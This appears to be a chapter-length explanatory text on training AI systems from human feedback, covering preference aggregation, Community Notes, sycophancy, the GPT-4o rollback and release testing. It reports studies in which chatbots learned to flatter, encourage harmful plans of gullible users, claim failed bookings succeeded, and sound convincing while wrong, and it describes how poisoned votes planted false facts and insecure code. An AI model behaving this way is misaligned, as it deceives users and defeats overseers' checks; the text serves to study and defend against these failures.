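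B could still be the right answer. If the majority would give A 10 points and B 9, while the minority would give A 0 and B 10, B has the higher average, 9.4 to 6. But if the majority would give A 10 and B only 1, while the minority would give A 9 and B 10, A has the higher average, 9.6 to 4.6. People's rankings can be the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons, however many it has. Preference learning does get the order right if people's differences from the average follow the same pattern for every answer, as when they come from ordinary random noise.

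Their example of the harm is an assistant for students applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from a mention of the grants and 20% gain 10. Users gain 1.2 points on average, but four in five prefer the answer without the mention, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

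The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport. If the 60% who like short answers claimed to rank them A, C, B, B's average win rate would fall from 70% to 40% and A would come first.

### How far training can fall short of average welfare

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much benefit users could lose. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any permitted policy could give users to the average benefit of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half of what was achievable. The paper assumes that each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by their own Bradley-Terry formula, where β is how reliably they choose the answer they value more.

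If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. To see why, suppose 10% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 90% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.044. In any comparison with the special answer, the minority nearly always picks it, while the majority picks the other answer only 55% of the time because it hardly cares. The result is a 50–50 split. All the other comparisons split evenly too, so the data cannot reveal which answer is special. Yet it is worth 0.1 on average, compared with 0.04 for each of the rest. A person who cares enormously still has only one vote, and her choice can't become more certain than 100%.

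Standard preference training can do worse than this minimum. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion can be close to β when β is large, and it never exceeds the square of the bound above, or 6.4 for β = 5. With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially in β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons are between answer A or B and a popular answer C that the starting model almost never produces. The reward model learns how often A and B lose to C but very little about how they compare with each other. The penalty keeps the policy from moving to C, so it has to choose between A and B, whose scores are the least reliable. DPO has the same problem. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can be when the compared answers come from the starting model.

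An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a vote. It matches the lower bound exactly, with or without the penalty. Among the tenant's three answers, it would choose A. That could still be the worse choice, as the first set of points above shows, because the guarantee only limits the worst possible loss. Nobody has shown that deployed chatbots have losses close to those in these constructed examples.

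### Predicting a range of scores

The least ambitious remedy keeps one reward model but has it report disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean m and spread s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) ÷ √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that people choose A 92% of the time. With spreads of 2, it predicts 64%. Unlike the 100 reward heads described earlier, whose differences shrink as data accumulates, this spread remains however many people answer.

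One test of the method used Anthropic's public preference data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model was trained without labels showing which quality each rater had judged. In models trained on only one kind of judgment, the answer's text explained 77% to 89% of the variation in scores. In the model trained on both, the share fell to 53%, so the model had detected the conflict between them.

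They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of pairs. A distributional model that ranked answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted range did so in 13.4%, but its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Without this ranking method, the distributional models preferred the harmful answer slightly more often than the ordinary model did.

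Caution works well for harmful answers, but it would also stop the assistant from mentioning the Pell Grant, since most students would rather not read about it. In that case, the developer should treat the wide range as a warning and have the assistant ask whether the student needs financial aid.

### A profile for each person

If the assistant knew what each user wanted, it could give A to the 60% and B to the 40%, and everyone would get their first choice. Training a separate reward model for each person would take far too many comparisons, so most of the learning has to be shared. One approach scores an answer for person j as

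reward = w_j1 × f₁(answer) + w_j2 × f₂(answer) + …

The factors f might correspond to brevity or formality. The developer learns them from everyone's choices, and only the weights w differ from user to user. If answer A scores one point higher on brevity and one point lower on detail than answer B, a user with weights of 2 for brevity and 1 for detail has a reward gap of 1 and picks A 73% of the time. Each choice she makes helps narrow down her weights.

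In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues reported that about ten answers were enough to fit a new user's weights on the shared factors. People preferred the resulting replies to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. Ten choices between two options can distinguish at most about 1,000 kinds of user. Someone whose taste matches none of the shared factors will get a poor profile however many questions they answer.

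Other systems ask no questions at all. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, keep a written memory of preferences and learn from ordinary conversation which of them to use:

1. A small language model turns remarks into notes with a condition and an action, such as "when solving algebra, show each step".
2. For each new request, the software looks up relevant notes and ranks them by relevance plus a personal bonus. It computes the bonus from two lists of numbers, one that lasts across sessions and one that starts afresh each time.
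3. The chatbot answers with the top notes in its prompt.
4. The user's next message provides a weak reward. Words such as "redo" count against the answer and words such as "thanks" count in its favour, but less so if the subject has changed.
5. If the reward is above that user's running average, both lists move towards the notes the chatbot used. If it is below, they move away.

A complaint may have nothing to do with the notes, so the software scales each update by an estimate of whether the notes were responsible. Suppose a user's average reward is 0.4 and she then writes "redo", which counts as a reward of −1, or 1.4 below her average. If the software had found a closely relevant note, it assumes something else was at fault and multiplies −1.4 by 0.2, for an update of −0.28. If it had found nothing relevant, it multiplies −1.4 by 0.9, for an update of −1.26. When Hao and colleagues removed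 this step, the lists grew out of control and drifted in the wrong direction.

With simulated users working on mathematics and programming, the system completed about as many tasks as a strong baseline that wrote reflections after each session, but it ran out of time less often and required less effort from users. The program that writes the notes found 97.5% of the preferences in a test set, but only 37.7% of its notes were correct, so the system relies on the ranking to keep bad notes out of the prompt.

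A profile that learns from users' thanks may also learn to flatter them. If the tenant thanks the assistant most when it says her landlord is wrong, a note to "take my side" will rise in the ranking. An ordinary reward model averages over tenants and landlords, which partly cancels out such wishes, but a personal one can satisfy each person's. In the worst case, the assistant tells tenants that the deadline is 14 days and landlords that it is 30. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting profiles to style and format and taking facts from the same source for everyone.

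### Rewarding what opponents both approve

Some outputs can't vary from person to person. A correction under a social media post has one text for all readers, including those who dislike it. Community Notes, which began on Twitter (now X) in 2021, lets volunteers write such corrections and rate one another's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The software counts these as 1, 0.5 and 0, and fits the formula

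rating = baseline + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The baseline is the general level of ratings, and the rater term measures how generous a person is. The software infers a person's viewpoint from who tends to agree with whom. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) note that the inferred viewpoint closely follows political leaning, with negative numbers for the left and positive numbers for the right. The note term is the approval that remains after the formula accounts for generosity and viewpoint. X shows a note to everyone only if this term is high enough.

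Suppose the baseline is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and viewpoints are −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning raters. Left-leaning raters give the first note 0.9 on average, and right-leaning raters give it 0.1. The formula fits these ratings with a note term of 0 and a note viewpoint of −0.4. Both groups give the second note 0.8 on average, so its note term is 0.3 and its viewpoint is 0. If nine in ten raters lean left, the first note has the higher average rating, 0.82 compared with 0.80, but only the second can appear under the post.

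This calculation is idealised. The real one also pulls every note term towards zero, which has a larger effect on notes with few ratings. Two equally good notes can therefore get different scores if one came later and fewer people rated it.

### Training AI systems to write the notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers including members of the Community Notes team, proposed letting language models write notes while people still decide which ones to show. People's ratings would also train the models, a method the paper called reinforcement learning from community feedback. The models would then be rewarded for satisfying people who usually disagree with each other, rather than an average rater.

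X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest, the Community Writer, which the same team runs at SpaceXAI. One of its two writing models had extra training on what raters had found helpful. Other models discard drafts that they predict raters won't approve, and another deletes published notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed to everyone, using 22% of the volunteers' ratings. The number of notes shown per day, by people and AI together, rose by 86% in about a year. These are the company's own figures, and they don't separate the effect of the training from that of the filters.

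Outside studies have found that AI notes do well, but their results differ on how well. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of the first seven months, X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, but the two groups wrote about different posts. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 compared with 0.18), though the difference in how many would have been shown was not statistically significant.

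Their results by viewpoint are less encouraging. Using a model fitted to individual ratings, they estimate that the AI's advantage on the 0-to-1 scale is about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The smaller number matters more for a system that depends on approval from both sides.

Volunteers can also correct an AI draft instead of only rating it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these "collaborative notes" in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Revisions generally made the notes more helpful, especially when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. The model was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, but rarely adopted opinions about policy. Even so, X showed collaborative notes less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, partly because too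 few people took part. The collaborative notes also mostly dealt with posts that had attracted no other notes, which may have been harder cases.

Both sides may approve a false note, or fail to agree on a true one. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), Renée DiResta describes running a bot that writes notes correcting election rumours. When a false story spread that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution, people and bots proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts, and only about 2% had been approved when she checked. Her bot's notes on harmless subjects such as body odour did well, while notes saying that COVID vaccines are safe met a hostile reception.

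X's rules strengthen the incentive to avoid such subjects. An AI writer with a success rate of 10%, after subtracting notes that raters reject, may publish 50 notes a day, and one with a rate of 20% may publish 500. DiResta's bot began writing about health partly to improve its numbers. A model trained on the same feedback could also learn to avoid contentious subjects and become very good at correcting claims few people care about.

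### Who is missing from the pool

All these methods learn only from the people who take part. Community Notes depends on volunteers, and about 40 contractors supplied the feedback for InstructGPT. The publication Indicator reports that a very small group of hobbyists and researchers now runs the AI accounts that write many of the notes, and that their technical choices affect which languages and topics the notes cover.

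PRISM, the dataset used earlier to correct for harsh raters, was designed to include a wider range of people. It recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries, including samples representative of the UK and the US. Participants described themselves and their values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many on controversial subjects, and scored the replies. Because each score is linked to a person, researchers can recompute the results for different groups. PRISM found that which models rank highest depends partly on who does the scoring.

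For Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025), researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. Better recruitment can't fix this, because when the available answers all reflect similar values, people with other values can't express them by choosing between two. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write contrasting answers, which made it easier to learn different groups' preferences. They then collected almost 200,000 comparisons this way from people in the same countries.

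A representative pool of raters is not enough for the students who need Pell Grants. If they make up 20% of both users and raters, the other 80% of raters will still outvote them when everyone's ratings train a single reward model.

### One standard, personal profiles or common ground

The case for a single standard is that it treats everyone the same and outsiders can inspect and challenge it. A tenant and a landlord who ask about the same deposit should get the same deadline for returning it. A single standard is also easier to check for bias than millions of personal profiles, which a developer can't easily audit. But someone has to choose the standard, and if it comes from pooling many people's votes between answers, the totals can conceal how much is at stake for a minority.

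Personal profiles avoid that conflict when one user's answer doesn't affect anyone else, as with the length of a reply. Putting such choices to a vote would needlessly make some people worse off. The most serious objection to profiles is that what a user wants can harm her or other people. For example, a profile that reflects a landlord's wish for a longer deadline helps him but hurts his tenant.

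Researchers call the Community Notes approach bridging. It suits a text that everyone will see, because a majority can't impose the text alone. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 that found 97% of them entirely accurate, so requiring approval from both sides can produce reliable text even on a divisive subject. However, either side can block a correction by refusing to approve it. The method also measures viewpoint as a single number, usually close to a position between left and right, so it gives no special protection to a small group whose concerns are unrelated to that divide, such as tenants where most people own their homes.

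## Shared biases, flattery and sabotage

Collecting more feedback averages out random mistakes. It doesn't help when most people share a bias, when a few users reward advice that harms them, or when somebody votes dishonestly to change what the agent tells others.

### Agreement, length and confidence

Suppose the tenant writes that her landlord has 7 days to return the deposit, although the law gives him 14. She will probably react more warmly to an assistant that agrees than to one that corrects her. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells people what they want to hear rather than what is accurate or good for them. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had this fault.

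*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that had learned from human feedback. The assistants judged a poem or an argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. Their accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even hesitantly. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user merely questioned its answers.

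To look for the cause, they examined 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people chose, though not always the best. People also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed the chance that people would choose a reply by more than about 6 percentage points.

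Training can turn a small lean like this into a strong one. If people choose the agreeable reply 56% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward that is higher by log(0.56 ÷ 0.44), or 0.24. Suppose the two replies were equally likely before training. Under the earlier formula for the best policy, with a penalty of λ = 0.1, the agreeable one becomes 11 times as likely as the other. Collecting more comparisons would only measure the lean more precisely, not remove it. The margin of error on the 56% is about 3 points with 1,000 comparisons and about 0.3 with 100,000. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when a lean in preference data carries through to a model's behaviour.

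In practice, when Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, perhaps because the model also rewarded things other than agreement. They also used the same reward model to choose the best of many replies, and the chosen replies were more truthful when its prompt included an explicit request from the user for truthful replies.

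More recent work suggests that people's preference for agreement is weak and depends on who is choosing. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade, from 0 to 6, how much the replies in three collections of human choices agreed with the user. Many pairs of replies received the same score, and the table's third column covers only the pairs whose scores differed. For pairs where the user had made a false moral or interpersonal claim, the fourth column gives the share of choices that went to the more agreeable reply minus the share that went to the less agreeable one.

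| Collection | Who chose | More agreeable reply chosen, when the two differed | Lead of the more agreeable reply when the user was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public data | Crowdworkers playing the user | 59% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website that compares models | 59% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 52% | −2.3 points |

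The researchers work at Meta, which also collected the Community Alignment dataset. Its questions and replies differ from those in the other datasets, as do its annotators, so the comparison can't show that these annotators are harder to flatter.

Agreement is often the right response. In the first two collections, people also favoured the more agreeable reply by about 14 points when the user's factual claim was true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn from such cases that agreement is rewarded, then agree with users who are wrong. They suggest checking how many of the users' claims in a dataset are true, and rebalancing the data before training.

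Researchers also found sources of sycophancy other than human raters. In one experiment, an AI judge scored replies for qualities such as empathy and social harmony. A small Llama model trained on those scores agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than one trained to suppress the same qualities. The researchers had picked these qualities because they expected this effect, and randomly chosen qualities increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Placing a conversation with a different person there also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. A personal profile can therefore make an assistant more sycophantic even if nobody has trained it on the user's thanks.

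The evidence on length and confidence comes from older work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or long. They also cite a study in which training on upvotes from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites produced longer but worse replies.

### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

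Raters who share a bias all make the same mistake, so comparing their ratings won't reveal it. The sign of a shared bias is that approval rises faster than accuracy, which a developer can see only on questions with known answers. To test for this, Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, using RLHF with three different rewards. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge whether the models' answers were right. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

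| Task | What earned the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | A reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions | A reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

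Training barely made the models more accurate. The story model's invented evidence became more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read but could pass the few tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones but made more errors.

The result became a standard example of RLHF going wrong, but the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never received the stories. The problem was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut short.

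Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1, which could reason before it answered. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, whereas in the original setup it had fallen as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but the decline may also have depended on the older model. They tested only this setup and did not repeat the human study.

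*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who argue that many developers cut long texts to save computation, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to read a long source. This defence narrows the claim considerably. The experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but better evidence about training in which neither the model nor the source of its reward can check the facts, so the model can increase its reward only by sounding right. Tenants provide that kind of reward when they rate answers about a statute they haven't read.

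*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern when comparing a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's replies received the top rating, but misleading language also became more common. On a test of political neutrality, for example, vague "weasel words" increased by 9.8%, and true but misleading statements increased by 4.1%.

The best remedy for this is to reward accuracy directly. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on whether its answers were actually correct, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Another remedy is to help people judge answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures false trust, the share of answers people accept as correct that are actually wrong. Half of the AI's answers in this study were wrong. False trust was very high when people saw only arguments for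 an answer, and lowest when they saw arguments for and against it. Raters might also choose better if they saw both sides.

### The few users who reward harmful advice

A bias doesn't have to be common to affect training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, a training method similar to DPO that needs only individual examples labeled good or bad, rather than pairs. After each round, the updated chatbots held new conversations and received new ratings.

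In one scenario, users told the chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Most of these users rewarded sensible advice, but a minority, whom the researchers called "gameable", gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them. Each user had a short background description, which for gameable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result did not depend on the descriptions calling these users gullible.

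Average approval can easily hide this harm. Suppose harmful encouragement raises approval among the 2% from 40% to 90%. Approval among all users then rises by one percentage point, which looks like a small improvement. A reviewer who reads 200 randomly chosen conversations will find about four with such users, and standard tests may include none. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original. The company will find the harm only if it examines the training conversations, especially highly rated ones that contain dangerous advice.

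Williams and colleagues tried adding a veto, in which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data. They tested four versions, including one with written principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. The veto often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the drug scenario, GPT-4o-mini recognised the harmful conversations well, but the chatbot still learned bad behaviour from borderline ones that passed.

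In another scenario, the veto replaced one kind of deception with another. The chatbot's booking tool had failed, and ordinary training taught it to tell users that their booking had succeeded. With the veto, it stopped lying but began talking users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. The judge was less likely to recognise this as harmful.

Williams and colleagues also mixed in safety training examples, using them for as much as 75% of the data. This barely reduced the harmful encouragement but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

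All of the users were simulated, and nobody knows how many real users would reward harmful advice. The effect appeared in Llama and Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, but the incentive doesn't depend on the size of the model. A chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. It has much more information about a user, particularly one with a stored profile, and can adapt to that person's weaknesses.

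### From trolls to planted facts

People can also mislead an agent deliberately. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it down within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of these messages only repeated what users had told it to say, so the episode doesn't show how much Tay learned from users.

Meta took a similar risk in 2022, when it put a chatbot with 175 billion parameters on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) argues that paid crowdworkers can't provide enough data and may not share the interests of people who use a chatbot by choice. But a public website also attracts trolls. In related research, Meta's team found that judging each user's whole record generally detected trolls better than judging each message separately, because a troll tends to cause trouble repeatedly.

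For example, suppose one user in ten is a troll, trolls give a false label 80% of the time, and honest users do so by accident 10% of the time. After one false label, the probability that a user is a troll is 47%. After three in a row, it is 98%. This calculation works only if the developer can tell which labels are false. If the developer treats any label that disagrees with the majority as false, someone like Maya, the only user who knows about a new law, looks like a troll.

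A false fact in an otherwise normal assistant is harder to notice than abusive behavior taught by trolls. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, revised 2026), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested whether one ordinary user could plant such a fact. The user could only send the model messages and vote on its replies, not edit the training data or write the replies himself. Each main test used 2,000 training examples, 200 from this user and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback.

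The votes promoted claims about an invented animal, false financial news, and code that skipped a security check when connecting to a website. In multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false claim about the animal 65% of the time, up from 5%, and the false financial news 81% of the time, up from 34%. When users asked for code without offering a choice, 60% of the model's solutions contained the security flaw. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so an ordinary test of ability would not have revealed the sabotage.

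The results for facts were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With 200 false examples, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, it repeated the falsehood in 16% of its answers. It may be easier to make a model do more of something it already does, such as writing careless code, than to teach it a new fact.

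The attack had a far smaller effect when the models were trained with DPO instead of KTO. The false claim appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones, though Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to the earlier ones. The experiment shows that the attack can work, but not that anyone could change a leading chatbot this way, because the models had only about 7 billion parameters and commercial systems may have filters that the experiment lacked.

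Its most worrying result is that the number of false examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In the financial test, 100 false examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time. The ordinary feedback was about other subjects, so it did little to counteract the false examples. A memory that all users share faces the same risk.

A few false votes can be enough when few honest users vote on the same topic. Suppose an assistant receives a million votes, and someone uses one account to cast 20 of them for a false deposit deadline in one small state. Those votes are only 0.002% of the total, but if five honest users cast one vote each on that deadline, the attacker has 80% of the votes on the topic. If the company counts only one vote per account on each topic, the attacker's share falls to 17%. In a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these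 votes, this limit moves the false answer's reward from 1.4 points above the true answer's to 1.6 points below it.

Sabotage of this kind tends to show up as a burst of similar votes, often from one account or several new ones, on a subject that few other people ask about. Honest users can also cause a burst, for example when a law changes and many tenants correct the assistant in the same week.

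### What the defences cost honest minorities

A limit on votes per account is easy to add, and the experiment by Hillel and colleagues supports it indirectly, since fewer false examples should have less effect. But an attacker with 20 accounts gets his 80% back. Checking identities makes extra accounts harder to open, but it also excludes people who can't or won't identify themselves. The limit affects honest experts too. If a housing lawyer corrects 20 different answers about deposits in her state, her corrections may count as only one vote, depending on how the company defines a topic.

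Robust averages reduce the influence of extreme ratings. If nine people give a reply 80 points out of 100 and two saboteurs give it 0, the mean falls to about 65, but the median, the middle score, stays at 80. The median doesn't help once the attacker controls most of the ratings, as in the example with 20 votes. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels. In the earlier Pell Grant example, the mean effect of mentioning the grants is a gain, but the median effect is a loss of 1 point, so a company that used medians to stop trolls would remove information that poor students need.

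A company can also refuse to train on a topic until enough people have rated it. With a minimum of 30 accounts, neither the lone attacker nor the five honest tenants would change the deadline. If five new people rate the topic each month, reaching the minimum will take six months. The delay mainly affects people with unusual questions, such as speakers of small languages, patients with rare diseases and residents of small states. The company can shorten the delay by sending rarely rated topics to a reviewer instead of ignoring them. But review takes time, and an attacker with 25 accounts could still bring the tenants' topic up to the minimum.

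Independent raters can catch feedback that rewards obviously harmful answers. The evidence from Williams and colleagues is mixed and concerns AI judges. Human reviewers might notice more of the subtle cases, but they would cost more and have to read private conversations. They can also mistake feedback that reflects unfamiliar needs for bad feedback. Someone who knows nothing about a religious diet might reject a restrictive meal plan that people who follow the diet had good reason to like.

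For facts, the strongest defence is to check the claim against a reliable source before training on it or storing it. Wen and colleagues' results with a model trained on whether answers were actually correct support this, although they studied unintended errors, not sabotage. If the assistant takes the deposit deadline from the statute, neither 20 false votes nor a misconception shared by most tenants will change the deadline it gives.

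This still leaves out knowledge that no official source contains yet. Patients may notice a drug's side effect before it appears in medical references, and an assistant that accepts only verified claims would reject their reports along with the false ones. Memory systems like those described earlier, which label unverified claims, can keep such reports for checking.

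## Testing an update before and after release

An update can earn more reward in training without teaching the agent what people meant, so developers also need to test it against something other than the signal that trained it. If a company trains the tenant's assistant on thumbs-up ratings and then judges the new version by the same kind of ratings, a flattering reply with the wrong deadline can score well both times. OpenAI made a similar mistake with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

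### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o ran in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests many small changes to a model separately and then combines them into one update. The GPT-4o update included changes involving fresher data, the model's memory of each user, and users' feedback. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing rewards.

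Changes that each look harmless can cause problems when combined. Suppose training rewards an honest reply 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4 points. Any one change leaves the honest reply 0.6 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering reply 0.2 points ahead. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

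The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Results on fixed sets of questions, on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Experienced staff also talked to it, and some said it "felt" slightly off. People at OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no release test measured it. The company trusted the users' reactions over its testers' unease and released the update.

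The A/B test was not an independent check, because it partly measured the same reactions that OpenAI had just trained the model to get. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and usage.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

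OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. OpenAI also thought the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes another explanation from Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the original system message had unintended effects. Neither of OpenAI's two statements on the update compares it with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed.

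The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the version OpenAI launched won the A/B test because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had found it sycophantic. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. In both accounts, the company launched the version despite a warning from experienced testers.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. On 2 May it said that faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and improve its fixed tests and A/B tests. It said it would announce even subtle changes, along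 with their known limitations, and might let volunteers try some updates early.

### A test plan

A company could test an update to the tenant's assistant as follows:

1. Give the old and new versions the same tasks with known answers, such as 500 questions about deposits with deadlines taken from the statutes. Keep these tasks out of training.
2. Test for behaviour that the reward might encourage. If the reward comes from thumbs-up ratings, include users who are confidently wrong.
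3. Report results for separate groups, such as tenants, landlords and speakers of each language, as well as the average.
4. Ask people who supplied none of the training feedback to compare the two versions without knowing which is which. Have a housing lawyer check the legal facts.
5. Release the update to a small random share of users, and decide beforehand which results will bring the old version back.
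6. Measure outcomes again weeks later, such as whether tenants recovered their deposits.

In step 1, the developer should compare the versions question by question. Suppose the new version gets 30 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 15 right that the old one got wrong. Its score falls by only 3 points, but if the update had made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would occur only about 4% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses a paired test of this kind to compare models.

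Checking many groups produces false alarms. If the company checks 20 independent groups at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even when nothing has changed. It should choose the groups in advance and repeat any surprising result on new data.

The rollback rule needs numbers too. Suppose the old version gives a wrong deadline in 1% of answers, and the company will restore that version if reviewers find 20 or more wrong deadlines in 1,000 answers from the new one. An update that is no worse would trigger a rollback less than 1% of the time. The rule would catch a tripling of the error rate about 98% of the time, but a doubling only about half the time.

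### Testing for sycophancy

Researchers have several ways to carry out step 2 for sycophancy, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three of them. The first, SycEval, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one when the answer is disputed. The second counts how often the model echoes a user's opinions on philosophy, politics and language technology. The third, ELEPHANT, checks for replies that go too far to protect the user's self-image. SycEval can also count how often a model gives up a wrong answer for a right one. Developers need both SycEval counts because a model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on the first, even though it could not accept a correction.

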